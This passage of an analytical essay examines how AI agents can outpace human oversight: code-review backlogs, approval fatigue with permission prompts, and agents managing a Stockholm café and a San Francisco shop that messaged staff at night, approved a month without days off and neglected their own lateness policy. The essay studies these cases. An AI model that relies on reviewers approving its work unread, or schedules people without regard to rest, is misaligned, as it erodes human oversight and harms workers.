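With enforced waiting, the software holds an action back until a person approves it or a set time has passed. Telling the agent to wait is less reliable. Yue did so, and the instruction disappeared, but a lock in the email software would still have worked. Agents differ greatly in how well they follow instructions about time. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work on a task for a set period, GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 in only 4%. Asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Fable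 worked only 1.9 times as long. These agents were told to keep working, not to hold off, but the results suggest that whether an agent would follow a request to "give the manager an hour" depends heavily on the model.

What happens at the end of the wait matters more than its length. If the order goes through after an hour unless the manager objects, the agent is still treating silence as approval, and an extra hour makes little difference at 2 a.m. When an action can't be undone, it is safer for the agent to act only after a clear yes. The drawback is that a good order may miss a supplier's deadline while the manager sleeps, so the manager might want to approve small orders in advance.

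Confirming every step would also use up the time the agent was supposed to save. At ten seconds each, 300 deletions would take 50 minutes to approve. Approving one list is quicker, though people may stop reading a long list carefully. If an action can be made reversible, the agent can act immediately and people can check afterwards. For example, if deleted emails stay in a recoverable folder for 30 days, their owner has a month to notice a mistake. A cloud provider could do the same with deleted databases and their backups, which would protect customers from both fast agents and careless employees.

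## What happens when agents produce more than people can check

The manager can stay late to read one 10,000-word report from the agent, but if the agent sends twelve every night, one for each product line, reading them takes more than eight hours a day. A longer deadline wouldn't help, because the next twelve arrive before the manager has finished.

Software companies already have this problem and have the best records of it. A programmer who wants to change a company's code submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes with a description. A colleague reads it and approves it, comments on it or asks for changes. Merging the pull request adds the changes to the shared code. Review catches mistakes and keeps more than one person familiar with each part of the code. Agents now write many pull requests, usually on behalf of a programmer who submits them.

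### A queue that grows every day

Suppose an agent submits 4,800 lines of code a day. The only reviewer checks 400 lines an hour and has three hours a day for reviewing.

- Lines checked each day: 3 × 400 = 1,200
- Lines left over each day: 4,800 − 1,200 = 3,600
- Backlog after five days: 5 × 3,600 = 18,000 lines, or 45 hours of checking

The reviewer needs 15 working days to clear that backlog at three hours a day, so a change submitted the next morning waits three weeks. Doubling the agent's speed wouldn't get any more code approved. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes this as the bottleneck moving from writing code to verifying it.

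The reviewer could instead skim all 4,800 lines in three hours, spending 2.25 seconds on each line rather than 9. For illustration, the table assumes that there is one fault in every 100 lines and that careful reading catches 70% of faults and skimming catches 30%. The last row also assumes that the riskiest quarter of the code contains half the faults.

| What the reviewer does each day | Lines approved | Faults caught | Faults missed |
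|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 1,200 lines carefully and leaves the rest waiting | 1,200 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| Skims all 4,800 | 4,800 | 14.4 | 33.6 |
| Reads a random 1,200 carefully and approves the rest unread | 4,800 | 8.4 | 39.6 |
| Reads the riskiest 1,200 carefully and approves the rest unread | 4,800 | 16.8 | 31.2 |

Skimming catches more faults than careful reading because the reviewer sees more code, so it may well feel productive. But it lets through more than nine times as many faults. Reading only the riskiest quarter of the code does slightly better than skimming, and would do better whenever that quarter contains more than about 43% of the faults. This depends on someone knowing which code is risky.

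### Longer reviews at hundreds of firms

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared firms before and after adopting AI coding agents, using records from a company that tracks the work of engineering teams. They used firms that adopted later or not at all to estimate what would have happened without the agents. The August version of the paper covers 718 firms and about 700,000 workers up to March 2026.

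After adopting agents, firms produced 30% more lines of code but did not finish significantly more tasks in Jira. The estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. The tasks don't seem to have become bigger, since Chen and Stratton used a statistical model to predict how long each one would take and found no change.

A revision in November added data up to August 2026. The table's figures come from Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), a newsletter on software design. The August figures for reviews and comments come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an article written by AI.

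| Change after a firm adopts agents | August version, 718 firms | November version, 655 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished issues | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Time in review | +49% | +56.1%, from submission to approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

In the newer data, agents seem to help firms finish more work, but the increase is much smaller than the increase in code. Pull requests wait 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review takes 58.5% longer. Firms have responded by moving people, putting an estimated 43.4% more labour into review and 22.7% less into coding. They can't easily add reviewers from elsewhere, because 82.8% of reviews come from people who already know that part of the code.

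Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, find a similar pattern in other data. Across four major app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage didn't. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard formula for combining two inputs, that elasticity gives an exponent of 1 − 1 ÷ 0.25 = −3. If *A* is AI effort, *H* is human effort and both count equally, then:

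- output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)
- with *A* = 1 and *H* = 1, output = 1
- with *A* = 2 and *H* = 1, output ≈ 1.21
- with unlimited *A* and *H* = 1, output ≈ 1.26

The equal weights are an assumption, and other weights would change the numbers. But the formula shows why doubling agents' work can add so little, and why doubling it again adds even less.

The extra code isn't the only reason that reviews take longer. Before firms adopted agents, reviewers asked for changes on 13% of pull requests, and afterwards on about 25%, according to Pipeline Mag. The average size of a pull request didn't change significantly, so each one apparently needed more repair. If every returned pull request needs another full review, and has the same chance of coming back again, the average number of reviews for each is 1 ÷ (1 − the share returned):

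- Before: 1 ÷ (1 − 0.13) ≈ 1.15
- After: 1 ÷ (1 − 0.25) ≈ 1.33
- Total reviews, with 23% more pull requests: 1.23 × 1.33 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 1.42

Reviewers would then have about 42% more reviews to do. A little over half of the increase would come from the larger number of pull requests, and the rest from more of them coming back for another review. Pipeline Mag blames the quality of the drafts rather than their number, which seems too strong, partly because reviewers may have become stricter. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that their company began to require a senior colleague's approval for AI-written code after such code caused outages.

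Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly, which suggests that most reviewers at these firms were still reviewing work properly. Woodruff had written a few days earlier that most teams end up approving work without really checking it, and withdrew the claim after reading the paper. Woodruff still points out that firms paying for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that the paper has no data on outages.

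### Approval without comment

At another company, reviewers did start to approve more pull requests without comment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The firm reached that goal in the tenth month. By then, it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI, up from almost none at the start.

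The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Automated reviewers soon covered more pull requests than humans did, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Yet developers undid or fixed merged changes no more often than before. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught the faults, or the code was good enough to need little comment. Some faults could also take longer to show up than the study lasted.

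*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same change within individual reviewers. It compared the first and second halves of the reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on public software projects in 2025. The share of approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while the share of requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

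On the same projects, approval of pull requests written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient about everything. The agents' later pull requests weren't any smaller, either. Yu and colleagues think habit explains the results better than justified trust does, because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But approvals probably come with fewer comments than requests for changes anyway, so some of that link may be automatic. Yu and colleagues also had no measure of whether the agents' code improved during the year, and if it did, the reviewers were right to approve more of it.

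The same thing can happen with an agent's requests for permission. Many agents ask before they run a command, change a file or send a message. Suppose the manager gets 100 such requests a day, 99 of them harmless, and needs 20 seconds to read each one properly. Reading them all takes 33 minutes. Suppose also that the manager would notice the bad request half the time. Reading a request is then worth the effort only if:

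- 0.01 × 0.5 × the cost of a bad approval > 20 seconds
- the cost of a bad approval > 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes of the manager's time

Opening the wrong supplier's website costs far less than that, so the manager can reasonably approve such requests without reading them. Placing the wrong order could cost far more. But if both kinds of request appear in the same box with the same button, the manager may have learned from 99 harmless approvals that day that clicking yes is fine. By the hundredth request, the manager may no longer be looking for faults, and Mackworth's experiments with the clock hand showed that rare faults are hard to spot even for someone who is trying.

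An agent that asks its manager about everything relies on the manager to pay as much attention to the last request as to the first. Each request makes the agent look more cautious, but it is more cautious only in a narrow sense.

### Tired reviewers and AI reviewers

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports how reviewers at a large multinational software company were coping. It draws on interviews with 24 developers, most with heavy review loads, and a survey of 2,590 more in July and August. The table gives the answers of people who had also worked as developers before AI began writing code.

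| Compared with before AI-assisted coding | Yes | No, the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping up with reviews is harder | 56% | 22% |
| Review is more mentally draining | 56% | 24% |
| I have less patience and focus for review | 53% | 19% |
| I more often review less thoroughly than I wanted to | 47% | 19% |
| I more often feel pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |

One interviewee, whose managers wanted people to stay in full control, said they suddenly had no patience left "to sit and read line by line". Another complained of having to coach an agent through a code author who simply passed the comments on to it. In the survey, 49% said that authors were now more often unable to explain a change, while 26% said this happened less often. So the volume of code may be only part of what tires reviewers.

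Respondents compared how they felt with how they remembered feeling a year or more earlier, and only 9% of those invited answered. The questions were about review in general, so the survey didn't separately measure the strain of supervising several agents at once. Someone who supervises five agents has to read their output and keep switching between five tasks, which could well be more tiring than ordinary review.

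Having a second AI system do the checking is the obvious solution, but it may not help people keep up. In the survey, people who used AI to help with reviews found it no easier to keep up, and if anything slightly harder, with a weak correlation of 0.16. Overall, 82% had used AI this way, and most of those who rated its effects said it had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%).

That doesn't show that AI review fails. Several interviewees had turned to it because they were overwhelmed, so the difficulty probably came first. Almost everyone in the survey had at least seen AI comments on pull requests, which leaves hardly anyone to compare them with. Each review could also be getting faster while the number of reviews grows even more quickly.

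AI reviewers also give people more to read. Of those surveyed, 53% said that AI comments were too long or complex at least half the time, and 54% said that AI reviewers missed important issues at least that often. Nearly 80% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's August version had used AI review tools, but the tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests, according to Pipeline Mag.

### Who decides how much there is to review

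Reviewers can't read as fast as agents write, yet many companies depend on them to keep up. To call this capacity projection, we would need evidence that agents produce so much because they judge reviewers' speed by their own. The evidence mostly suggests that people are responsible for the volume. A coding agent normally does the tasks it receives, and developers and managers decide how many to give it. In the study by He and colleagues, an executive set the target. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees mentioned needing to merge three pull requests a week, and another said that leaders assume AI can do a job in 40 minutes and don't count the time review takes.

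Those leaders are making a mistake similar to projection. They start from the agent's speed and don't adjust enough for the people who have to check its work. But this is a mistake humans make about other humans, so a better-designed agent wouldn't prevent it.

Poor drafts are also weak evidence of projection, since an agent would write the same subtle bug however fast it thought the reviewer could read. A missing explanation would be stronger evidence, because it might mean the agent assumed the reviewer knew what the agent knew. But Newman and colleagues' survey suggests this problem has become less common. Only 20% said descriptions lacked needed context more often, while 47% said less often. Some interviewees disagreed, saying AI-written descriptions often leave out the reason for a change. Most were senior developers with a lot to review, so they may have been thinking of harder cases.

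Agents have some control over the size of each pull request, but studies conflict on whether that size has changed. Chen and Stratton found no significant change, and Yu and colleagues found none over seven months. However, a study by He and colleagues found that the added pull requests were larger. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 60% of developers said pull requests were too large more often than before, and 13% said less often.

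Even a 2,000-line pull request wouldn't show what the agent assumed about its reader. The agent may have finished the task without considering that anyone would review the result, and it usually can't see how many other pull requests are waiting. Researchers could test whether the agent lacked information by giving it the same task twice, once with a note that the reviewer has half an hour. If the pull request is shorter with the note, the agent could allow for the reviewer's limited time but needed to be told about it.

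One way to test for projection is to give agents with large and small context windows the same finished change, written by someone else, and ask them to divide it into parts that a person could review in one sitting. If agents project, those with larger windows would make larger parts. Comparing changes the agents wrote themselves would be a weaker test, since an agent with a small window might write smaller changes because it can't handle larger ones, not because it thinks the reviewer can't.

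### Output that a reviewer can handle

If an agent knew that the reviewer in the example can check 1,200 lines a day, it could write fewer lines, choose the most useful changes and spend the rest of its time testing them. Newman and colleagues asked developers which changes to the review process they had used or seen, and which two had helped most. An agent could make several of these changes itself. The last column divides the figure for "helped most" by the figure for "used or seen", to show roughly how popular each practice was among people who knew it.

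| Practice | Had used or seen it | Named it among the two most helpful | Share of those who knew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author reviews the change before submitting it | 41% | 27% | 66% |
| Reviewers get more context on what the author intended | 36% | 26% | 72% |
| The change must be ready before anyone reviews it | 41% | 15% | 37% |
| The system blocks changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% | 61% |
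| Reviewers learn how the author made the change, including any use of AI | 18% | 10% | 56% |

Newman and colleagues stress that developers reported these practices helped, but nobody measured whether they did. Still, the popularity of reviewing a change before submitting it makes sense if poor drafts are part of the problem. If this review brought the share of returned pull requests back down from 25% to 13%, the average number of reviews per pull request would fall from 1.33 to 1.15, or about 14%. That would help, but the reviewer in the example faces four times as much code as they can check, so the agent would also have to write much less.

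Splitting 4,800 lines into 24 pull requests of 200 lines each doesn't reduce the total either, but smaller changes are easier to understand, and the reviewer can approve the simple ones without waiting for the rest. One interviewee asks the team to submit a short plan with each change, explaining the design and the reasons for it, so a reviewer can decide whether the idea is sound before reading the code.

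A summary of the risks could help the reviewer find the quarter of the code that most needs careful reading. Developers seem to want something like this, since 79% of those asked how they use AI in reviews said they use it to understand a pull request or guide their review. But an agent that overlooked a fault when writing the code will probably leave it out of the summary too. Newman and colleagues also cite research suggesting that directing reviewers' attention can make them worse at finding other defects. A different model could write the summary, and reviewers could still read a few randomly chosen changes from those the summary treats as safe.

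Fewer and better questions should reduce approval fatigue. If 90 of the manager's 100 daily requests concern actions that are easy to undo, the agent could take those actions and keep a list. The manager could then spend two minutes on each of the other ten, six times as long as before, and finish in 20 minutes instead of 33. One interviewee has an AI reviewer present its comments one at a time, because scrolling through 15 of them was unbearable. Another had let an AI reviewer post comments automatically, but started sorting through them personally after colleagues complained that there was too much to read.

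Shorter messages alone won't help much, however. When developers ranked ways to improve AI reviews, they put adjusting the length, tone or format of comments near the bottom, with an estimated 1% chance of coming first, compared with 20% for running several passes or several agents over the same pull request. Developers apparently mind a wrong comment more than a long one, so an agent that kept its messages short but didn't check them would still waste the reviewer's time.

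Companies have a strong reason to speed up review. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, as Woodruff reports it, software output grows by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace and by 341.4% if it speeds up as much as coding does. Better drafts and clearer summaries would shorten the time to approval, but so would approving changes without reading them. To tell which is happening, a company could plant a few known faults in test changes and count how many its reviewers catch.

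## Sleep, hunger and fatigue when an agent plans people's work

An employee whose boss is an AI agent that decides when work happens may have less choice about putting it off than a reviewer with too much code to check, who can leave some until morning. In 2026 Andon Labs, a startup that tests agents by giving them real businesses to run, put one in charge of a café in Stockholm and another of a shop in San Francisco. Both agents hired people and organised their work. Each business had only a few employees, so most of the evidence below is anecdotal, but replays of one of the shop agent's decisions provide some numbers.

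### A café manager that works all night

The Stockholm agent, Mona, started with a lease and some money. *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Andon Labs told Mona to try to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the details itself and ask for any tools it needed. Mona found suppliers, obtained permits and advertised for staff. It hired two baristas after phone interviews and manages them through the workplace chat service Slack.

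One of the baristas, Kajetan Grzelczak, told the news agency AFP that the pay was good but that Mona messaged him at all hours of the night. It also forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for café purchases himself, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*. Andon Labs says Mona sends midnight messages because it works around the clock.

Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports two more mistakes. Mona booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff. The café had been getting 50 to 80 customers a day, so the event would bring in two to three days' worth of customers at once. Mona also arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the café was locked and the driver had nowhere to leave the boxes.

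Of all these events, the night messages look most like capacity projection, because Mona never sleeps and the messages burden Grzelczak, who does. Whether Mona's plans required him to be awake depends on the message. A reminder about milk can wait until morning, but a question that Mona needs answered before a bakery's order deadline can't. Brooks reports that Mona sometimes missed those deadlines anyway, despite running all night, and that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

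It is much harder to show that Mona wrote at night because it took its own wakefulness as a guide to the baristas'. Suppose the software runs Mona in half-hour cycles, day and night. If Mona deals at once with whatever it finds in each cycle, it will send messages at night without assuming anything about sleep. For a barista who works 40 hours a week:

- Cycles in a week: 168 × 2 = 336
- Cycles in working hours: 40 × 2 = 80
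- Share outside working hours: 256 ÷ 336 ≈ 76%

If Mona were equally likely to write in any cycle, about three-quarters of its messages would reach the barista off duty, and a third would arrive during an eight-hour night. Andon Labs could compare these figures with the Slack records. A much lower share at night would suggest that Mona makes some allowance for sleep, although it could also be lower because less happens in a café at night.

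Mona may also have had no clock, or had one and ignored it, as the models tested by Cheng and colleagues mostly did. Its instructions could also be the cause, since in Brooks' account they mention profit but not working hours. Giving Mona the time and the staff rota whenever it runs, and asking it before each message whether the recipient is probably asleep, could help separate these explanations. If it answers "yes" and sends a routine message anyway, it has the information that people sleep but gives it little weight.

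The forgotten holiday requests don't look like projection. An agent that projects its memory expects people to remember as much as it does, but here the barista remembered his holiday and the agent didn't. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told Brooks that Mona's limited context window probably explained its ordering mistakes, and it may well explain the lost requests too. A staff calendar that the software always loads would probably solve this.

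The Sunday delivery is a less clear example. Scheduling it for 5 a.m. seems to ignore sleep, but an agent that assumed its staff were awake could have asked one of them to open the door. Mona apparently hadn't accounted for the fact that someone would need to. Nextgov's reporter mentions staff having to come in before dawn, so the agent's mistakes may have made them lose sleep even if its planning never took sleep into account.

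Andon Labs also changed the model that Mona runs on, from Google's Gemini in the accounts by AFP and Brooks to GPT-5.5 by Nextgov's visit in June. Grzelczak said that the earlier version was relaxed about new ideas and didn't push, while the newer one checks the stock down to the box and asks whether anyone tried to sell a table some cinnamon buns. If he is right that the model caused the change, the choice of model affects how much attention an agent requires from its staff. But this is one employee's impression, and Nextgov doesn't say which model booked the delivery.

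Mona's mistakes also took up the time of people outside the café. After ordering the wrong thing, it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY". A supplier has to stop and read each email marked as urgent, even though marking it takes an agent no effort. Willison (2026) objects that such experiments take time from people who never agreed to take part. The baristas at least knew about the experiment, since Mona's job advertisement began by saying that an AI was hiring.

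### A shop manager that rarely says no

The San Francisco agent, Luna, received a budget of $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to open a shop and make a profit. It hired two full-time workers, according to *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay.

Luna let one employee sign up to work every day in May, until humans stepped in. If each shift lasted eight hours, the month would have come to:

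- Every day: 31 × 8 = 248 hours
- Weekdays only: 21 × 8 = 168 hours

That is 48% more work than a normal month, with no day off. A manager that never tires and assumes the same of its staff might set such a schedule. But the employee had volunteered, so Luna may have taken the request as evidence that this person could manage it.

Several models replayed the decision 21 times in total. They refused the schedule in about two-thirds of the replays, and most of the refusals cited overwork. The models took human fatigue into account without a specialist's help, which is the best evidence from either business against the idea that agents assume people have unlimited stamina. The share is uncertain because there were few replays and they came from a mix of models. If exactly 14 of the 21 were refusals, the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 83%.

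About a third of the models still allowed the schedule. They may have assumed that people don't tire, or they may have accounted for the risk and treated it as one an adult can choose to take. Asking each model how tired the employee would be by the end of the month would help distinguish these explanations.

How an employee requests shifts could also matter. If they ask for the whole month at once, the lack of days off is obvious. If they claim one shift at a time, each request looks ordinary, and the agent will notice the problem only if it checks the calendar. Researchers could test the same month both ways. If the models refused the full month but accepted it shift by shift, their mistake would be losing track of the total rather than misjudging the employee's stamina.

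Luna also approved leave freely. That might show that it understood people's need for rest, but it could equally come from a habit of agreeing to employees' requests. The habit would also explain the May schedule, which was what the employee wanted. Projection explains only the schedule, because an agent that thought its staff could work without rest would have had little reason to approve so much time off, unless it was simply being agreeable.

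Luna was patient about lateness as well. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, and opened the shop 68 minutes late on a day when they were working alone, according to TechFeed. Luna's own staff handbook promised a formal warning after three unexcused latenesses in 30 days, and dismissal if they continued. At the employee's rate, the third would be expected around the fourth shift:

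- 3 ÷ (17 ÷ 23) ≈ 4.1 shifts

TechFeed reports that Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 and let the other 11 pass. It gave warnings and arranged extra training over several months, but took no action on the employee's contract. Staff at Andon Labs eventually told it to look up its own policy. Luna first suggested a formal warning and then recommended dismissal, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes Andon Labs describing the case as "admittedly one where we had to remind her to act".

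A manager that expected people to be as reliable as software would presumably have acted much sooner than Luna did. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks a human boss would have too. But Luna's patience isn't good evidence that it understood tiredness. Ynetnews reports that Luna was patient partly because the handbook had dropped out of its working memory. Employees are also late for reasons unrelated to tiredness, such as a cancelled bus.

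Forgetting caused trouble as early as the day after the shop opened, when Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. The email interrupted everyone, including anyone who was supposed to be resting.

It isn't clear which model was responsible. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while TechFeed names Claude Opus 4.8. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows that by December the screen in the shop displayed Claude Fable 5.2. The current model may handle a rota better than the one that lost it.

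### What working-time law requires

An employer has to follow working-time law whether a person or a program writes the rota. The table gives the main rules for an adult in an ordinary café or shop job. All three sets have exceptions, and in Sweden a collective agreement can change some of the limits.

| Limit | EU Working Time Directive | Swedish Working Hours Act | California Labor Code |
|---|---|---|---|
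| Daily rest | 11 hours in a row in every 24 | 11 hours in a row, normally including midnight to 5 a.m. | No general minimum between shifts |
| Weekly rest | 24 hours in a row, plus the 11 hours of daily rest | 36 hours in a row, at the weekend if possible | One day in seven |
| Breaks | A break if the day is longer than six hours | No more than five hours of work in a row | Normally a 30-minute meal break in shifts of more than five hours |
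| Weekly hours | 48 on average, including overtime | 40 ordinary hours | No general maximum for adults, but higher pay above 40 |

The May schedule would have broken California's day-of-rest rule if Luna had imposed it. Because the employee volunteered, its legality is less certain and would depend partly on what the employee knew. In a 2017 case against the retailer Nordstrom, California's Supreme Court held that employers must tell workers about their day of rest and must not push them to give it up, but that workers who know their rights may choose to work. The court also counted the seven days by the employer's fixed working week, rather than over any seven days in a row.

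The schedule also made little sense for a shop that was supposed to make a profit. California requires one and a half times normal pay for hours above 40 in a week, and for the first eight hours on the seventh day in a row of a working week. For seven eight-hour shifts:

- Normal pay for the first five days: 40 hours
- Higher pay for the last two: 16 × 1.5 = 24 hours' pay
- Total: 64 hours' pay for 56 hours of work

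Giving the last two shifts to someone on the same wage who wouldn't earn overtime would have saved eight hours' pay every week. An agent that cared only about profit should therefore have refused, so it is more likely that the agent simply wanted to please the employee.

An agent can easily overlook meal breaks, because a rota can look full and fair without them. An employee who is alone in a shop can't leave for lunch unless someone else comes in or the shop closes. A rota of eight-hour shifts worked alone might meet the limits on weekly hours and still give nobody a proper chance to eat, so the agent has to schedule a half-hour meal break.

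The Sunday delivery in Stockholm came at 5 a.m., at the end of the hours that Swedish law normally reserves for rest. A barista who finished cleaning up at 7 p.m. on Saturday and met the driver would get only ten hours of rest, one short of the required eleven. The early start would also cut into the weekly rest, which under the law should preferably fall at the weekend.

A midnight message is harder to classify. If answering it counts as work, it interrupts the barista's rest, and a new 11-hour rest starting at 12:05 a.m. would end at 11:05 a.m. By sending the message, the manager would have made the barista unavailable for a 7 a.m. shift. But a quick glance at a phone may not count as work, and workers don't have to answer a message that can wait.

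How quickly a worker must respond can affect whether standby time legally counts as working time. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that a Belgian firefighter's standby time at home was working time because he had to reach the station within eight minutes. In later rulings, courts have considered how severely such demands limit the person's free time. Messaging a worker every night at midnight with a ten-minute deadline would therefore carry more legal risk than sending the same messages with no deadline. American employers have a related problem with pay, and Kelley (2023) discusses on-call time and breaks among the risks that AI creates under wage law.

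Grzelczak complained that Mona didn't respect his right to disconnect, and Brooks says messages outside working hours are frowned upon in Sweden. A legal right to disconnect lets employees ignore work messages when off duty. France has required larger companies to negotiate over it since 2017. The Swedish Working Hours Act has no separate right to disconnect, so a complaint there would rest on the rules about rest periods, the general duty to provide a healthy workplace, or a collective agreement.

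Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg that the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. That counts in its favour, but the account comes from the company's chief executive and doesn't mention the night messages. Inspectors could have approved the café after checking the kitchen, the contracts and the first-aid kits, without looking at the Slack messages.

Even an agent that knows the limits can apply them wrongly. Murcia (2026), in *Confirman una indemnización de 1.500 euros para el personal de limpieza*, reports on a Spanish case about hospital cleaners whose employers had counted their daily rest as part of their weekly day and a half off. The employers made this mistake without an AI, but a program that checked each rule separately could easily do the same. The EU's minimum daily and weekly rest periods add up to 35 hours, but a rota with only 24 free hours would seem to pass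 both checks, because the same hours satisfy each of them.

### Trips, timetables and training plans

An agent can also exhaust someone it doesn't employ, by writing a plan that the person then tries to follow. Suppose the manager asks for a short trip to visit a supplier. The agent books a flight that lands at 11:30 p.m. and a factory tour at 7 a.m.:

- Landing, passport control and the journey to the hotel: in bed by 1 a.m.
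- Getting up, dressing and travelling to the factory: awake at 6 a.m.
- Time left for sleep: 5 hours

Software that checks only for overlapping events would accept a plan with a late flight and an early tour the next morning. A better check would measure the time between arriving at the hotel and having to get up. Checks for meals should also measure the time available. A plan that lists "lunch, 12:00 to 12:20" between meetings on opposite sides of a city leaves no realistic time to eat, while one with 90 free minutes near some restaurants does, even if it doesn't mention food. A test that counted the word "lunch" would wrongly score the first plan higher.

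If a student has 60 hours of reading and five days until an exam, an agent may simply assign 12 hours a day. It can make this mistake without assuming that the student can concentrate as long as it can, just by treating the exam date and the reading list as fixed without checking whether the schedule is possible. A useful agent would say that the reading doesn't fit and suggest what to skip.

As with the manager's deadline, a researcher could ask the agent for the estimate separately from the plan, in this case how many hours a day a student can study well. An agent that answers "12" may be projecting its own capacities, but it may also have learned the figure from students who boast about how hard they work.

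Exercise programmes should be easier for language models because people have written so much about them. Published training plans contain rest days, so a model that copies their usual form will include some without accounting for fatigue. The risk is greater when a user asks for something unusual, such as hard training every day for a month. Luna accepted a similar request, and an agent that tends to agree might accept this one too.

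### Conversations that run through the night

A friend talking at 2 a.m. will eventually want to go to bed, but a chatbot won't, so the person has to end the conversation at an hour when they are probably least able to decide sensibly. The person loses sleep because of this difference in stamina. But a chatbot that only answers questions has no plan that requires anyone to stay awake, so this case doesn't meet one of the conditions for capacity projection.

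An agent that ends every answer with another question, or proposes a new task at 3 a.m., helps keep the person up. This behavior may come from learning that people like such offers rather than from an assumption that they don't need sleep. Some models do bring up sleep. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude has told users to go to bed. A model that assumed people were as tireless as itself would have no reason to give that advice, though without a clock it may give it in the middle of the day.

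The harm from these late-night sessions is hard to measure, because people who can't sleep may turn to a chatbot. Someone who chats until four in the morning and feels terrible the next day might have been awake until then anyway. Researchers could compare the same person's sleep on nights when the chatbot suggests stopping at midnight and nights when it doesn't, randomly choosing which nights get the suggestion. If people sleep more on nights with the suggestion, the conversations were keeping at least some of them awake.

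## Training with simulated users and charging for human effort

Before the manager's agent started work, its developers may have trained it on thousands of practice tasks in which another language model, called a simulated user, played the manager. A simulated user answers every question within seconds, at any hour, no matter how many it has already answered. An agent that practises only with simulated users could learn to treat people as tireless without comparing them with itself.

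### How practice could teach an agent that people never tire

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training makes the choices that led to higher rewards more likely. A typical practice task with a simulated user goes like this:

1. The developer gives the simulated user a detailed goal and gives the agent only a vague request.
2. The agent works on the task and asks the simulated user whatever it wants.
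3. A program or another model scores the finished work.
4. Training adjusts the agent toward what it did in its best attempts.

If the score covers only the finished work, any question that helps even slightly is worth asking. Suppose the agent learns to ask 30 questions because the simulated user answers them all. If a real person has a 5% chance of giving up at each question, the chance of getting all 30 answers is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, but the training score doesn't reflect that risk.

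*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real purchases and found them fairly accurate for people who bought something but wrong about people who didn't. Real people who lose interest say they're busy, put off the decision or stop replying, while the simulated ones kept deliberating. The paper suggests the cause is language model training, which rewards helpful, responsive conversation and includes almost no examples of people disengaging.

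If an agent learns to expect endless patience because its simulated users had it, the error comes from training, not from the agent projecting its own stamina. The same is true of an assistant trained on simulated students who remember too much. Giving the agent a different simulated user might change what it expects of people, but making the agent itself slower wouldn't.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) comes close to testing this. It trained one version of a model with patient simulated users and another with impatient ones, then tested both with patient users. When the models could choose how many questions to ask, the version trained with patient users got 1.9 fewer answers than when the number of questions was fixed, and the version trained with impatient users got 4.8 fewer. So the patience of simulated users in training seems to affect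 how much an agent asks later, at least when the later users are also simulated.

### An early case in a cooking game

Carroll and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, found a related problem in simpler agents. They built an environment based on Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen and must work around each other. Some of their agents learned by self-play, practising with copies of themselves. These agents cooked very well with their copies, but they did significantly worse with a model that imitated human play than agents designed to play with that model. A study with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

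Carroll and colleagues warn that agents that assume their partner is optimal, or similar to them, can settle into routines that people don't understand. Such an agent might wait at a counter for an onion that its human partner doesn't plan to pass. The more successful agents adapted to what the human was doing. A program that planned its moves in advance also did better when it took the human into account, but only if it had an exact model of that partner, so a rough idea of how people behave may not be enough.

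Self-play resembles projection more than practice with a simulated customer does, because the agent's only example of a partner is itself. But these agents had no other information about people, whereas language models are trained on a great deal of text about them. More varied practice also seems to help. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied the partners and the surroundings in training, and reports that its agents coordinated better than those trained with earlier methods. In the study, 73 people played with agents from six methods in random order.

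### Simulated customers and real ones

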